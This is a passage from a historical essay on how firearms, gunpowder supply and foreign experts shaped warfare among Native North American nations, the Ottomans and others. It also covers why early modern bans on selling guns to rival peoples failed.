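By 1670 guns were common among the Westos' neighbours in Virginia and North Carolina, and the Westos had moved south to the Savannah River to be nearer their victims. A group of South Carolina traders then encouraged other nations to raid the Westos. According to an English report, fewer than fifty Westos were left by 1682.

Carolina's new partners carried the raids farther. Between 1703 and 1705, Yamasee, Creek and Cherokee armies destroyed most of the remaining Florida missions and took some 1,300 captives in one expedition alone. Better-armed nations had long attacked the Chickasaws of northern Mississippi, who began trading regularly with Carolina in the 1690s. A French commander soon estimated that 700 or 800 of the Chickasaws' 2,000 fighting men had guns, and that the Chickasaws killed three of the neighbouring Choctaws for each one they enslaved. The French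 in Louisiana responded by arming the Choctaws.

Raiders enslaved as many as 50,000 people between 1660 and 1720. Silverman, who compares this trade with the exchange of guns for slaves in West Africa, believes it declined mainly because so many nations had guns that raiding became too dangerous. There were also fewer people left to capture, because war, slavery and smallpox reduced the region's Native population from about 199,000 in 1685 to 67,000 in 1730. South Carolina's planters were meanwhile turning to enslaved Africans. The colony imported 67 in 1716 and 1,700 a year within a decade. This increase followed a general Native rising against Carolina in 1715, so it may have been as much a result of the decline in raiding as a cause.

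### Ten guns on the northern Plains

The fur trader David Thompson spent a winter in the late 1780s with Saukamappee, an old Cree who had joined the Piegans, one of the three Blackfoot tribes. Saukamappee described two battles with the Snakes, or Shoshone, one around 1730 and the other a few years later. In the first, both sides sat behind large shields and shot arrows until dark, and nobody died. In the second, Saukamappee was one of ten men with guns, and each had about thirty balls.

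The ten gunmen lay behind shields about sixty yards from the Snakes and shot the archers as they rose to draw their bows. By mid-afternoon men were crawling away from the Snake line, and the Piegans charged and took more than fifty scalps. Saukamappee was recalling, half a century later, a victory for which the Piegans had honoured him. But his story is easier to believe because he also admitted that the Snakes could have won by rushing forward with their clubs, since the gunmen had time to fire only twice.

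The Snakes had horses before the Piegans did, but no traders sold them guns. Thompson attributed the Piegans' later advance of 400 miles mostly to guns and iron weapons. The Snakes were still poorly armed in the 1820s, when Ogden apparently credited them with about 150 guns for at least 2,500 men (*Peter Skene Ogden*). Spanish officials in New Mexico restricted arms sales, and the Blackfoot lived between the Snakes and the British trading posts.

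| Nation | First regular supply | Main period of advantage | When neighbours caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee | 1630s, from the Dutch | Late 1630s to about 1660 | 1663 in the east, about 1700 in the west |
| Westos | By 1658, from Virginia | 1659 to the 1670s | By 1670 near Virginia |
| Chickasaws | 1690s, from Carolina | 1690s to the 1710s | By the early 1720s |
| Piegans | About 1730, through the Cree and Assiniboine | 1730s to at least the 1780s | Not fully by the 1820s |

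The periods are approximate, but the date of first supply can't explain such a large difference between them. The Haudenosaunee lost their lead within a generation because three European colonies were selling guns to the Susquehannocks, while the Piegans kept theirs for much longer because nobody was selling many guns to the Snakes.

### King Philip's War, 1675–76

The Native peoples of southern New England had few or no firearms during the Pequot War of 1636–37. By 1675, most of their fighters had flintlocks, according to Malone's *The Skulking Way of War* (1991). That year Metacom, the Wampanoag leader whom the colonists called King Philip, went to war with the English over land, the hanging of three Wampanoags, and a demand that his people surrender their guns. The Narragansetts and Nipmucs joined him. For nine months their gunmen ambushed militia companies and burned outlying towns, destroying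 twelve. The English lost about a tenth of their men of military age.

England could ship powder to its colonists, but Metacom's allies had to find theirs nearby. The colonies enforced their bans on arms sales unusually well. Pratt, in *Guest Review*, adds that the governor of New York restricted supplies and that the French were providing little by the winter of 1676. Native fighters who had begun the war with better weapons than the English were now short of ammunition.

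Native forces could still win a battle. At dawn on 19 May 1676, some 150 Englishmen attacked a village at the Great Falls of the Connecticut River and killed 200 to 300 men, women and children. The Mashantucket Pequot Museum's *Battle of Great Falls* (2018) describes how Native fighters then crossed the river on both sides of the English, who panicked at a rumour that Metacom was coming with 1,000 men. The pursuit continued for nearly eight miles, and the English lost their captain and 38 others.

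*The Battle of Great Falls/Wissantinnewag-Peskeompskut* (McBride, Naumec and colleagues, 2025) reports a lead bar and molten lead at the village site, which suggests that people had been casting bullets there. They could fight for eight miles, so their powder cannot have run out completely. But *The Battlefield Archaeology of King Philip's (1675-1676) Wars* (McBride and Naumec, 2025) concludes that the attack led to the break-up of the Native coalition, and the war ended in southern New England three months later.

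Hunger, disease and the Native allies of the English also weakened Metacom's coalition, so the powder shortage was only one cause of its defeat. The shortage still put Metacom at a disadvantage that the Haudenosaunee rarely faced, because they could buy from other colonies when one stopped selling.

### Repairs, bullets and gunsmiths

Native craftsmen learned to cast their own bullets from lead bars, shape gunflints as they had shaped arrowheads, and make minor repairs, which could include fitting new parts to a lock. Fausz (1979), in *Fighting "Fire" With Firearms*, quotes Governor Bradford of Plymouth complaining in 1628 that local Indians already had powder, bullet moulds and spare parts. Bradford was alarmed and probably exaggerated how many had them, but Origins' *“Allese Rondade”, that is to say, ‘Shoot!’* reports that archaeologists have also found smithing tools at Native sites.

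Native North American nations did not forge gun barrels or make powder. Mohawks who could cast their own bullets and change a flint still went to the Dutch for new guns and major repairs. A careful owner could keep a musket working for years, but he needed more powder for every shot. In 1716, Governor Vaudreuil of New France asked Paris for yearly gifts of 600 guns, 40,000 pounds of powder and 60,000 pounds of lead for the colony's Native allies.

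Gun repairs became a diplomatic issue. In 1659 Haudenosaunee speakers told the Dutch that it was "unbrotherly" to charge for repairs and keep people waiting. The Dutch gave them 75 pounds of powder and 100 pounds of lead. In 1693 Haudenosaunee leaders refused a gift of New York muskets because they were too heavy, and the governor ordered 200 light ones from London.

The French sent subsidised gunsmiths to live in Creek and Choctaw towns. The French could not match English gun prices, so they offered free repairs instead. The Carolina trader Edmond Atkin complained in 1755 that a man was happier to see his broken gun mended than to receive a new one. French smiths at first refused to mend English guns, which annoyed the Choctaw leader Alibamon Mingo because nearly all his warriors carried them.

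### Did dependence give Europeans control?

Silverman argues that needing European guns rarely put a nation under European control, because it could usually threaten to buy them elsewhere. In 1654 Peter Stuyvesant, the Dutch governor, approved a "moderate trade" in munitions despite his company's ban, because the Mohawks had told him they would otherwise have to go to the English. After the rising of 1715, the Creeks kept English settlers out of their territory but let the French and the Spanish build forts on its edges, so no single supplier could cut the Creeks off.

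The need for powder gave Europeans some influence over whom these nations fought. The Cherokees were the first to abandon the rising of 1715, because they needed ammunition against the Haudenosaunee and other enemies. Carolina restored their trade and sent them 500 muskets within months, and the Cherokees began a forty-year war with the Creeks. In the 1740s the Choctaws fought one another over whether to trade with the French or the English. The English party lost some 800 men, partly because supplies from distant Carolina were unreliable. Even so, Silverman finds no case in which a colonial government used the need for munitions to force a nation to give up land.

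Native nations lost much of this bargaining power as the European rivals withdrew. France gave up its mainland colonies in 1762 and 1763, Britain recognised the United States in 1783, and Spain had left Florida by 1821. Private traders still sold guns, but fewer governments were competing to give away powder and gunsmiths' services. Settlers began to take large areas of Haudenosaunee land only after the American Revolution. By then the settlers were also far more numerous, so the loss of rival suppliers cannot alone explain their success.

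Some nations kept getting guns. The Seminoles of Florida fought three wars against the United States between 1816 and 1858. Los Angeles Times' *When Native Americans were arms dealers* describes how they paddled to Cuba for guns, bought more from traders who followed the American army, and melted down the lead linings of sugar vats for bullets. The army fought them by burning their villages and killing their cattle. The Blackfoot also stayed well armed, but Publishers Weekly's *Thundersticks* notes that they had to accept very bad terms from American traders because they could not make guns.

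When Crazy Horse's band of Lakotas surrendered in May 1877, soldiers collected 120 rifles and muskets and 75 pistols. Crazy Horse gave up three repeating Winchesters. His people surrendered because the buffalo were disappearing, disease was killing them, and the cavalry kept attacking their camps and destroying their food. In *Shot through with Contradictions* (2018), Silverman adds that once the government had disarmed the Plains nations, it took their land even more freely and sent their children away to be re-educated.

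## Gunners, gunfounders and saltpetre

Native North American nations had many good shots but depended on Europeans for powder and for all but the simplest repairs. Every people that took up guns faced some version of this problem. Muskets need a steady supply of powder and lead. Cannons also need a great deal of metal, and people who know how to cast, place and aim them. Many rulers turned to foreign experts. This often worked for casting and aiming, which a few people could teach, but armies needed more powder every year.

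### Orban and the great gun of 1453

In 1452, while Mehmed II was building a fortress on the Bosphorus to control shipping to Constantinople, the Hungarian gunfounder Orban left the city and offered the sultan his services. The Greek historian Doukas, who does not name him, writes in *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks* that the gunfounder left because the Byzantine emperor had granted him a small salary and the court had not paid even that. Doukas believed that a quarter of what Mehmed gave Orban would have kept him in Constantinople.

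Mehmed asked the founder whether he could cast a gun big enough to break the city's walls. The founder said he could, and that he knew the walls exactly, but he could not promise to fire it. Mehmed told him to cast the gun and leave the firing to the sultan. Founding and gunnery were separate skills, and Mehmed evidently had gunners already. Around this time, the garrison of his new fortress sank a Venetian ship with a single stone shot.

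The founder needed three months to make the gun. Mehmed tested it at Adrianople in January 1453, after warning the townspeople about the noise. The stone shot flew a mile and made a hole six feet deep. Sixty oxen then hauled the gun towards Constantinople on thirty linked wagons. Four hundred men walked beside it to keep it from slipping off, while fifty carpenters and two hundred assistants went ahead to build bridges over uneven ground. The journey of some 230 kilometres took two months.

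In *The Siege of Constantinople, 1453*, Kritovoulos, a Greek who worked for Mehmed, gives less credit to one man. He describes the sultan consulting several cannon-makers, who already had some guns and advised adding a bigger one. They worked their bellows for three days and nights to melt the metal. Kritovoulos had heard that they used 1,500 talents of it, which would be 39 tonnes if he meant the ancient Athenian talent of about 26 kilograms. That is hard to believe. A huge bronze gun cast by the Ottoman founder Munir Ali in 1464, which survives in England, weighs about 17 tonnes.

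Mehmed brought some seventy guns to the siege, according to the University of Oxford's *Fall of Constantinople, 1453*, so Orban can have made only a small part of his artillery. Peifer writes that Mehmed hired German founders as well as Hungarian ones. Orban probably made the largest gun sooner than the sultan's other founders could have, but he needed the bronze, labour and oxen that Mehmed supplied. An emperor who could not pay one founder's salary could hardly have bought the metal for such a gun, so Constantinople lost less by Orban's departure than Doukas implies. Munir Ali's gun suggests that within about a decade the Ottomans no longer needed a foreigner to make guns of this size.

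### Exiles from Spain

Many of the Jews expelled from Spain in 1492 settled in Ottoman lands. *How Significant was the Iberian Jewish Contribution to Technology and Economic Life* (Braude, 1993) argues that the story that they taught the Turks to make firearms and gunpowder is a myth. The Ottomans had taken Constantinople and most of the Balkans before these exiles arrived, and no Iberian source credits the Jews of Spain with any special knowledge of weapons. The French traveller Nicolas de Nicolay wrote in 1567 that Iberian exiles had taught the Turks to make cannon, arquebuses and gunpowder, and the historian Fernand Braudel accepted a similar remark attributed to a Venetian diplomat.

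The exiles did bring one useful technique. By about 1510 they had founded a woollen industry at Salonica that used water-powered mills to thicken the cloth and make it more resistant to rain. Its main customer was the janissary corps, which may be how the rumour about weapons began. Braude thinks the rumour lasted because it suited many prejudices. It portrayed the Jews as treacherous and the Spaniards as foolish, and it reassured Europeans that the Turks could invent nothing for themselves. The same preference for a European explanation may have helped make Orban much more famous than Mehmed's other founders, including Munir Ali.

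The evidence for some later exiles is much better. In 1609 Spain began expelling the Moriscos, Spanish Muslims whom the crown had forced to become Christians, and their descendants. One of them, Ibrahim ibn Ahmad, known in Spanish as Rivas, had sailed to the West Indies with the silver fleets and seems to have learned gunnery from the soldiers on board. *The Morisco Who Was Muley Zaidan's Spanish Interpreter* describes his later career in Tunis, where he raided at sea and then received command of La Goulette, the fortress that guards the harbour. He found its gunners so ignorant that he wrote them a manual.

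Ibrahim wrote the manual in Spanish, the language of the books he drew on. Abd Al-Hamid dates it to 1632 and the Arabic translation to 1638. The translator was another Morisco, Ahmad ibn Qasim, who had been Spanish interpreter to three sultans of Morocco. He nearly gave up because Arabic had no words for many of the technical terms.

Abd Al-Hamid believes that the manual significantly affected how firearms were made. *The Morisco Who Was Muley Zaidan's Spanish Interpreter* calls it a curiosity that led to nothing, because no other technical books followed. At least six copies of the Arabic version survive, in cities as far apart as Algiers and Cairo, so people wanted to own it. But the copies do not prove that any gunner used it, and neither Abd Al-Hamid nor the paper names a foundry or battery that changed its methods because of the manual. Ibrahim was probably most useful in person, at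 his own fortress.

Moriscos also served in Istanbul. *Against All Odds* (Cevrioğlu, 2023) describes one named Antonio, an expert in petards (explosive charges for blowing open gates), who helped prepare the Ottoman fleet in 1633. Refugees like Antonio and Ibrahim had strong reasons to stay because they could not safely go home, whereas a hired founder could leave for a better offer, as Orban had done.

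### Deserters and captives

Deserters often brought recent knowledge of a particular enemy, and some Portuguese deserters in India also brought stolen guns. The best-documented case is Hans Jurgen Radis, whose advice about a hilltop redoubt enabled Zheng Chenggong to take Fort Zeelandia within weeks, after months of failure. Radis's knowledge of that hill would have been of very little use to anyone except Zheng.

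Rulers could also make captives work for them. In 1627 Koreans seized Jan Janse Weltevree, a Dutch sailor, and two of his shipmates when the three men went ashore for water. The court refused to let them leave and put them in the army. The other two died during the Manchu invasion of 1636–37. Weltevree served in the capital, and Korean writers describe him as a skilled maker of cannon. He was still in Korea in 1653, when another Dutch ship was wrecked off the coast and he came to interpret.

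Weltevree made no visible difference to how Korea fought. By contrast, the Chinese founders whom the Manchus captured in 1629–30 had made Hong Taiji's first heavy cannon by 1631. They may have been no more skilful than Weltevree, but there were several of them and they already knew how to work together. Hong Taiji was also planning a siege and gave them what they needed, whereas the Korean court lost interest in expensive armies after 1659.

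### What one expert could teach

A single visitor could teach a great deal if the right craftsmen were already there. The islanders of Tanegashima could already forge good iron, and a visiting smith showed them the one step they lacked, how to close a barrel. Gunners such as Babur's Ali Quli, or the Frenchman Saint-Mandrier, who served Morocco as master gunner and engineer, could train a crew while they worked. An engineer could lay out a bastion with pegs and rope and leave local labourers to dig the ditch and pile up the earth.

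Experts were much less useful where these supporting trades did not exist. The Frenchman Galliot taught the men of Agaja of Dahomey to dig entrenchments, which required only spades, but he could not have set up a cannon foundry there. Even if he had known how to cast a gun, Dahomey would have needed miners or merchants to supply copper and tin, and craftsmen to build the furnaces and make the moulds. Making muskets in quantity also depended on local craftsmen, since one foreign smith might make a few dozen a year and a king who wanted 10,000 needed hundreds of smiths.

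### Saltpetre

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur. Charcoal was easy to get wherever there were trees. Sulphur came from volcanic districts such as Sicily, and a powder maker did not need much of it. But saltpetre made up about 70 per cent of the powder's weight. It forms slowly in soil where dung and other waste decay, and it dissolves easily, so heavy rain washes it away. European governments had long sent men to dig it out of stables and dovecotes, which made the diggers very unpopular with the owners.

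Northern India, with its long dry season, many cattle and cheap labour, became the centre of world saltpetre production. In the eighteenth century, British gunpowder makers bought almost all their saltpetre from the East India Company, which auctioned it in London twice a year. Britain used so little saltpetre for anything other than gunpowder that historians can estimate the country's gunpowder output from its saltpetre imports.

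Britain therefore depended on a distant country for the main ingredient of its powder. Before the Company conquered Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, much of the supply came from land under Indian rulers. London merchants also sent powder to India, which took 17 per cent of London's powder exports in 1767, so some Indian saltpetre must have gone to Britain and back. Europeans had the ships and credit to buy saltpetre wherever it was cheap, but they did not have better soil for producing it.

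Several non-European states had easier access to saltpetre than Britain. Morocco had enough to export, and the Ottomans obtained the ingredients for gunpowder from their own lands. When Ottoman powder output fell short in the later eighteenth century, they modernised their powder works and, according to Muslim Heritage, became self-sufficient again. Japan had less saltpetre and relied partly on smugglers during its civil wars.

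### The cost of a powder mill

Between 1722 and 1798 British merchants set up five gunpowder works near Bristol and Liverpool to supply the slave trade, at a total cost of about £50,000. Figures survive for four of the works, which cost £9,000 to £14,000 each. That was two or three times the cost of a slave ship and its cargo, which came to about £4,600 for one Bristol voyage in 1745. A mine or paper mill near Bristol needed only about £2,000 of fixed capital.

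Machinery was only part of the expense. The owners of the works at Thelwall, near Liverpool, invested £9,577, of which £3,700 went into the plant and £2,203 into stock. Most of the rest was tied up in credit, because slave traders usually paid for their powder a year after they bought it. Two of the five firms borrowed money to buy ingredients. A king who copied the machines would still have had to pay for saltpetre and wages long before he had much powder. He would also have risked losing everything in an explosion like the one that flattened Thelwall in 1855.

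The British owners accepted these costs because they had a huge market. The powder mill at Woolley, near Bristol, returned an average of 16 per cent a year between 1746 and 1807. After an expansion in the 1730s, it could grind a hundred-pound barrel of powder in two hours. The imaginary forest people described at the start had 2,000 hunters. If each used a pound of powder a year, enough for roughly sixty shots, Woolley could have ground their annual supply in forty hours. A mill built only for those hunters would have stood idle for most of the year, and its powder would have been very expensive.

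Large buyers could influence what the mills made. African customers disliked fine-grained powder because it soaked up moisture in the tropics and could burst a cheap barrel. British makers developed a coarse, hard-dried powder for them that kept for a long time and cost about half as much as the best grades. African traders had no control over its supply, however. During the Seven Years' War the British government restricted the movement of powder even between Bristol and Liverpool. Four Liverpool merchants responded by building the works at Thelwall, but West African rulers who ran short had no comparable industry to invest in.

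### Powder for a thousand musketeers

The amount of powder an army needed depended first on the size of its guns. In *Global Military Transformations*, Ágoston gives the bore of the janissaries' lighter muskets as 11 to 16 millimetres. A 15-millimetre lead ball, which would fit the largest of these, weighs 20 grams, and a reasonable charge is half that weight in powder, or 10 grams. Governor Vaudreuil requested powder and lead for New France's allies in proportions that work out to about 13 grams of powder for a ball of this size, but his figure must have allowed for priming and waste.

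In a hard day's fighting, each man might fire thirty shots, the number of balls that each Piegan gunman carried against the Snakes. At Hoffman's rate for a matchlock from about the year 1600, this would take an hour of continuous fire. In many battles, men fired far fewer shots. In one account of Mohács, the janissaries fired only three or four times. The table shows how long three tonnes of powder would last 1,000 musketeers with no resupply.

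| Use | Shots per man | Powder used | Three tonnes would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard day's fighting | 30 | 300 kg | 10 days |
| Day with one short action | 4 | 40 kg | 75 days |
| Practice twice a week, five shots each time | 10 a week | 100 kg a week | 30 weeks |

Regular practice alone could thus empty the magazine in seven months. A commander short of powder could teach his men the movements with empty guns, but they would not get used to the noise, smoke and recoil. The table does not count powder lost to damp, theft or sale.

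Judar took about 14 tonnes of powder across the Sahara for 2,500 musketeers and a few light cannon. If the cannon had used none of it, the musketeers would have had enough for eighteen days of heavy fighting, which was ample for Tondibi but not for years of garrison duty on the Niger. Ottoman mills could make 760 tonnes a year. That would have supplied 25,000 musketeers, about as many men as the janissary corps could send on campaign in the 1690s, for a hundred days of equally heavy fighting.

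Cannon used powder much faster than muskets. Ibrahim ibn Ahmad told gunners to reduce the charge of one thin-walled cannon to half the weight of its ball once it had fired more than twelve times. At that reduced charge, a gun firing a 24-pound ball would burn 12 pounds of powder per shot, enough for 540 musket shots. Ten such guns firing fifty times each would use 2.7 tonnes, nearly the whole stock in the table. A ruler with a small supply of powder could arm a fair number of musketeers but could not sustain a long bombardment.

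### Bronze and iron cannon

Most early cannon-makers in Europe preferred bronze. According to Peifer, they could cast it with the methods they already used for church bells, and the barrels were dependable. Bronze also melts at a lower temperature than iron, and an overloaded bronze gun tends to bulge or split before it shatters. Its great disadvantage was that copper and tin were expensive. European founders bought copper from central Europe and tin from England, Spain and Germany. A ruler without mines could melt down old guns, bells or, as Sher Shah did in 1543, his soldiers' cooking pots.

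Iron ore was far more common than copper or tin, and cast-iron cannon were much cheaper than bronze ones. But they were heavier for the same size of shot, and a bad one could burst without warning. The founder needed a tall furnace with powerful bellows, usually driven by a water wheel, and enough ore and charcoal to keep it running for months. He also had to learn which ores and cooling methods produced sound guns. European founders took a long time to master this. England, Holland and Sweden then built large industries making iron guns.

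This difference affected what buyers could copy. A small team of foreigners could set up a bronze foundry wherever a ruler could find the metal, and the Ottomans, Mughals and Manchus all gained from such teams. An iron industry was much harder to move because it depended on forests, streams and hundreds of workers. China was an exception because its founders had been casting iron for well over a thousand years before the Portuguese arrived, so they needed only new designs.

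Cheap iron guns were especially useful at sea, where ships could carry their extra weight. In June 1633 an Ottoman fleet attacked two English merchant ships that were loading grain in the northern Aegean. Ships of their type carried twenty to thirty cannon, many along the sides, while an Ottoman galley had only three to five, all at the bow. The Ottomans defeated the two ships but suffered heavy losses, and their admiral, Cafer Pasha, nearly died in the fight.

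Cevrioğlu blames the admiral, who had been the palace's chief gardener. The Venetian representative in Istanbul complained that the admiral's only experience afloat was rowing pleasure boats on the Bosphorus. A better commander might well have lost fewer men. But the Ottomans chose to rely on galleys, which carried few guns, and any admiral would have struggled to use them against two high-sided, heavily armed ships. Foreign experts such as Antonio could improve the fleet's equipment, but they had no say in who commanded it.

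### Makers, partial makers and buyers

The seven cases can be compared most clearly by whether each army could have kept firing if foreign ships and merchants had stopped coming for several years.

| Case | Experts | Powder | Guns | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottomans | Own gunners and founders, with some foreigners | Own saltpetre and mills | Own muskets and bronze cannon | Maker |
| Mughal India | Own musketeers; many foreign gunners | Abundant saltpetre | Own muskets and cannon, some perhaps by foreign founders | Maker |
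| China and Korea | Own craftsmen; foreigners for new designs | Own, but unreliable in Korea | Own muskets and cannon | China a maker, Korea a partial maker |
| Japan | Own smiths and gunners | Own powder, with some imported saltpetre | Own muskets, few heavy cannon | Partial maker |
| Morocco | Many renegades and exiles | Own saltpetre | Some local work, many imported arms | Partial maker |
| West Africa | Own musketeers; smiths for repairs | Imported | Imported | Buyer |
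| Native North America | Own marksmen; simple repairs | Imported | Imported | Buyer |

Japan is the hardest power to classify. On guns alone it belongs with the makers, since it made its own muskets in great numbers and needed no foreign help with them after the 1540s. But its wartime armies would have had trouble replacing smuggled saltpetre quickly, a problem that mattered much less after 1615. Korea had only a few muskets, all in storage, before the Japanese invasion of 1592. A few years later its own craftsmen were making them, but its troops still ran out of powder at Kwanggyo Mountain in 1637.

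## Bans on selling guns and why they failed

West African and Native North American armies could not make their own powder, so a government that stopped all sales to them could have severely limited their use of guns within a few years. Popes and colonial assemblies banned sales and threatened sellers with excommunication or hanging. The bans usually failed because buyers found another seller, often a merchant from a rival country and sometimes an official of the government that had issued the ban.

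### The papal ban

The papal decree *In Coena Domini* listed supplying arms, ammunition or war material to "Saracens, Turks, or other enemies of Christendom" as one of its offences, according to the summary in Catholic Answers' *In Coena Domini* (2019). The penalty was excommunication, or exclusion from the sacraments, which only the pope could lift. Churchmen read the decree aloud at St Peter's in Rome every year on the Thursday before Easter.

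The pope relied on Catholic kings to publish the decree, and many of them disliked it because it also excommunicated rulers who imposed certain taxes without papal permission or tried clergy in royal courts. France and Portugal forbade its publication. Philip II of Spain expelled the pope's ambassador in 1582 for trying to publish it. Catholics still heard of it through their priests, and Charles Borromeo, the archbishop of Milan, had a copy posted in every confessional in his diocese. The yearly readings stopped in 1770. When Pius IX replaced the decree a century later, he left out the clause on arms.

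Protestants had no reason to fear excommunication. The pope had excommunicated Elizabeth I of England in 1570, and in 1579 she wrote to Sultan Murad III to open relations. In the letter, which Levantine Heritage quotes, she called herself a defender of the faith "against all kind of idolatries", a description likely to please a Muslim ruler. Murad let English merchants keep a house in Constantinople and trade freely.

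Bernardino de Mendoza, Philip's ambassador in London, complained about this trade in May 1582. In his letter, printed in British History Online's *Simancas*, he wrote that the Ottomans paid almost their weight in gold for English tin and lead, and that they needed the tin to cast guns. He added that the pope's ban made these cargoes doubly important to the sultan. If so, the ban had made the trade more profitable for the English by holding back Catholic competitors. Mendoza wanted Philip to act, so he probably exaggerated the price.

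The Ottomans needed few cargoes of tin. Their bronze was about a tenth tin, so 300 tonnes of cannon required roughly 30 tonnes of it, which one merchant ship could carry. Mendoza pointed out that Philip, having gained Portugal, could easily close the Strait of Gibraltar to English traders, which would have stopped such a ship. The English had already asked the sultan for another route, through Russia and down the Don to the Black Sea, but he never answered, and in 1582 their ships were still sailing past Spain and Italy.

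English merchants traded arms for saltpetre in Morocco, so England would have lost a source of this gunpowder ingredient if it had obeyed the pope's ban on such sales. In 1577 Elizabeth sent one of these merchants, Edmund Hogan, to Sultan Abd al-Malik to secure a supply. The next year, Abd al-Malik's army destroyed Catholic Portugal's army at Alcácer Quibir.

### West Africa

The Portuguese had little European competition on the West African coast for most of the sixteenth century, so they could refuse to sell guns without losing much business. The Dutch then began selling guns in large numbers, and the English followed. According to Whatley, the Portuguese soon did the same because they feared losing trade.

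The matchlock's faults also held back sales before then, so it is hard to tell how much the Catholic rules reduced them. But early Gold Coast purchases from the Dutch suggest that the Portuguese had chosen not to meet some demand.

Later governments also relaxed their bans. During the Seven Years' War, Britain banned private exports of gunpowder. Slave traders protested that guns and powder "greased the trade" and that their ships could not leave without them, and the government exempted the traders.

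### Virginia's hanging law

In August 1619 Virginia's first assembly made it treason to give or sell Indians any gun, shot, powder or other arms. The offender would hang "as soon as the fact is proved, without all redemption", in the modernized spelling of Liberty Fund's *Laws enacted by the First General Assembly of Virginia*. The next clause set a £5 fine for selling Indians an English dog or one of the larger hoes.

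The same assembly allowed every free man to trade with the Indians, which made the hanging law much harder to enforce. The law lasted less than forty years, and by 1658 the colonists were openly selling arms to nations they considered friendly. Nearly every other colony passed a similar law, and Bunk's *America's Original Gun Control* describes these laws as generally ineffective.

### New Netherland

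The Dutch colony of New Netherland repeatedly renewed its ban on selling guns, and each time its council explained what had gone wrong. New Amsterdam History Center's *Journal of New Netherland 1647*, written in the 1640s, describes how the trade began. The Mohawks bought a few guns from the English at very high prices. Dutch settlers near Fort Orange, now Albany, noticed this and sold their own guns to the Mohawks. Merchants in Holland soon heard about the profits and shipped over large quantities of guns. The writer was on the Dutch side and may have been too ready to blame the English for starting the trade.

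In March 1639 the Dutch colonial council imposed the death penalty for selling Indians guns, powder or lead. According to the ordinance, in New Amsterdam History Center's *Dutch colonial council minutes, 31 March 1639*, the sellers included servants of the Dutch West India Company, which ran the colony. The council offered informers 50 guilders, but a trader could take in at least as much by selling five pounds of powder to the Mohawks, who were paying 10 to 12 guilders a pound. Five years later a Dutch minister wrote that the Indians were getting guns "from our People", according to Vancouver Island University's *Dutch Minister Describes the Iroquois*.

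By February 1645 the colony was at war with its Native neighbours, and the council renewed the death penalty and added confiscation of the seller's vessel. In the ordinance, reproduced in New Amsterdam History Center's *Dutch colonial council minutes, 23 February*, the council admitted that the enemy was "better provided with powder than we" and was getting it from nations friendly to the Dutch. The king of France had also complained to the Dutch government that these sales were harming his subjects. O'Callaghan's *Laws and Ordinances of New Netherland, 1638-1674* lists another renewal in 1648, again on pain of death.

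The English and Dutch colonies each complained about the other's part in the gun trade. In September 1648 the commissioners of New England protested to Peter Stuyvesant, the Dutch governor, about gun sales at Fort Orange (*Commissioners of United Colonies to Stuyvesant*, New Amsterdam History Center). In *Director General Stuyvesant to Governor Eaton*, Stuyvesant warned the English at New Haven that a Dutch merchant they were sheltering had arrived with 500 or 600 guns for the Indian trade. This number was an estimate, based partly on a customer who had bought 50 guns and seen eight or nine more chests. Both sides had reason to exaggerate, but both complaints were probably true in substance.

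The Dutch government eventually concluded that it could not stop the arms trade without risking another war. Under an undated order, which a local-history website files under Brodhead's *History of the State of New York*, the council was to control the trade itself until it could safely forbid it. No colonist could sell arms without the council's knowledge and order, and the council was to charge 6 guilders for a gun and 6 stivers (0.3 guilders) for a pound of powder.

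Officials could profit from a trade for which they punished others. In a document filed under Brodhead, an officer of the colony complained that the governor, Stuyvesant, let his agents at Fort Orange sell guns. When Stuyvesant confiscated two private traders' goods in 1649, they reproached him in open court for his agents' sales. He replied that he would sell guns but would not allow them to. The officer was attacking Stuyvesant and may have exaggerated the reply, but Stuyvesant did approve a "moderate trade" in munitions in 1654.

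In August 1656, the council tried to limit the guns that colonists could own. Its ordinance, in the New Amsterdam History Center's *Ordinance for the more effectual prevention of smuggling*, barred anyone from importing a snaphance, an early kind of flintlock, or any gun barrel, finished or unfinished, except for one carbine with a barrel no longer than three and a half feet. Ships had to anchor at fixed places off Manhattan and unload in daylight, and smugglers had to pay five times the value of hidden goods. The council also admitted that people were publicly accusing it of having opened the trade, and that munitions were coming in from Virginia and New England as well as Holland. Searching ships at Manhattan could not stop the English from selling guns elsewhere.

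After taking New Netherland in 1664, the English dropped the death penalty for selling guns to Indians. A law in *Colonial laws of New York from the year 1664 to the revolution* let the governor license sales. It fined unlicensed sellers £10 for each gun and £5 for each pound of powder, and forbade them to repair Indians' guns. Two pounds of powder drew the same fine as a gun, so the law put pressure on the supply that Native fighters had to renew most often.

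### Why each seller kept selling

A colony could have good reason to sell guns even if it saw that they made its neighbours more dangerous. Suppose a Dutch and an English colony trade with the same Native nation. In this example, with invented numbers, selling guns brings a profit of 10, which the colonies split equally if both sell. Once the nation has guns, its raids cost each colony 6, whoever sold them. Each cell lists the Dutch result first.

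| | English refuse | English sell |
|---|---|---|
| **Dutch refuse** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **Dutch sell** | 4, −6 | −1, −1 |

If the English refuse, the Dutch gain 4 by selling and nothing by refusing. If the English sell, the raids will come anyway, so the Dutch lose 1 by selling and 6 by refusing. The Dutch do better by selling in both cases, and so do the English. Both therefore sell and lose 1 each, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused.

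An individual trader had even less reason to hold back, because he kept his profit while the whole colony suffered the raids. The death penalty could deter him only if he expected to be caught and hanged. By 1656 colonists and neighbours were blaming New Netherland's council for not enforcing its earlier bans.

The table also leaves out the benefits of arming an ally. The Mohawks brought the Dutch furs, and they had warned that they would go to the English for munitions if the Dutch refused to supply them. For the Dutch, the benefits of arming the Mohawks might outweigh the risks, and refusing could lead to war. Powder given or sold to an ally could still end up with an enemy, as the Dutch council had found by 1645.

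If raids cost each colony 12 instead of 6, an agreement not to sell can now hold, because a colony whose rival refuses to sell loses 2 by selling and nothing by refusing. But each colony has to trust the other, because if its rival sells, it loses 12 by refusing and only 7 by selling.

### Plymouth's death penalty

New England came close to this second situation in King Philip's War. Plymouth had long fined people for selling guns to Indians. In 1651–52 it fined Nicolas Hide £25 for selling one gun, according to *Plymouth Colony Records*. On 4 August 1675, a few weeks after the fighting began, the colony's council of war introduced the death penalty for anyone who sold, bartered or gave an Indian a gun or ammunition, "directly or indirectly". If the proof was insufficient, the older printed law applied. The order appears in a later volume of the *Records*, with a marginal note that the General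 Court, the colony's assembly, confirmed it in 1676. Historians sometimes date the death penalty to that year.

The ban came too late to keep guns from Metacom's allies, but it could still help cut off their powder. This time the New England colonies and New York withheld supplies, and Native fighters were short of ammunition within a year.

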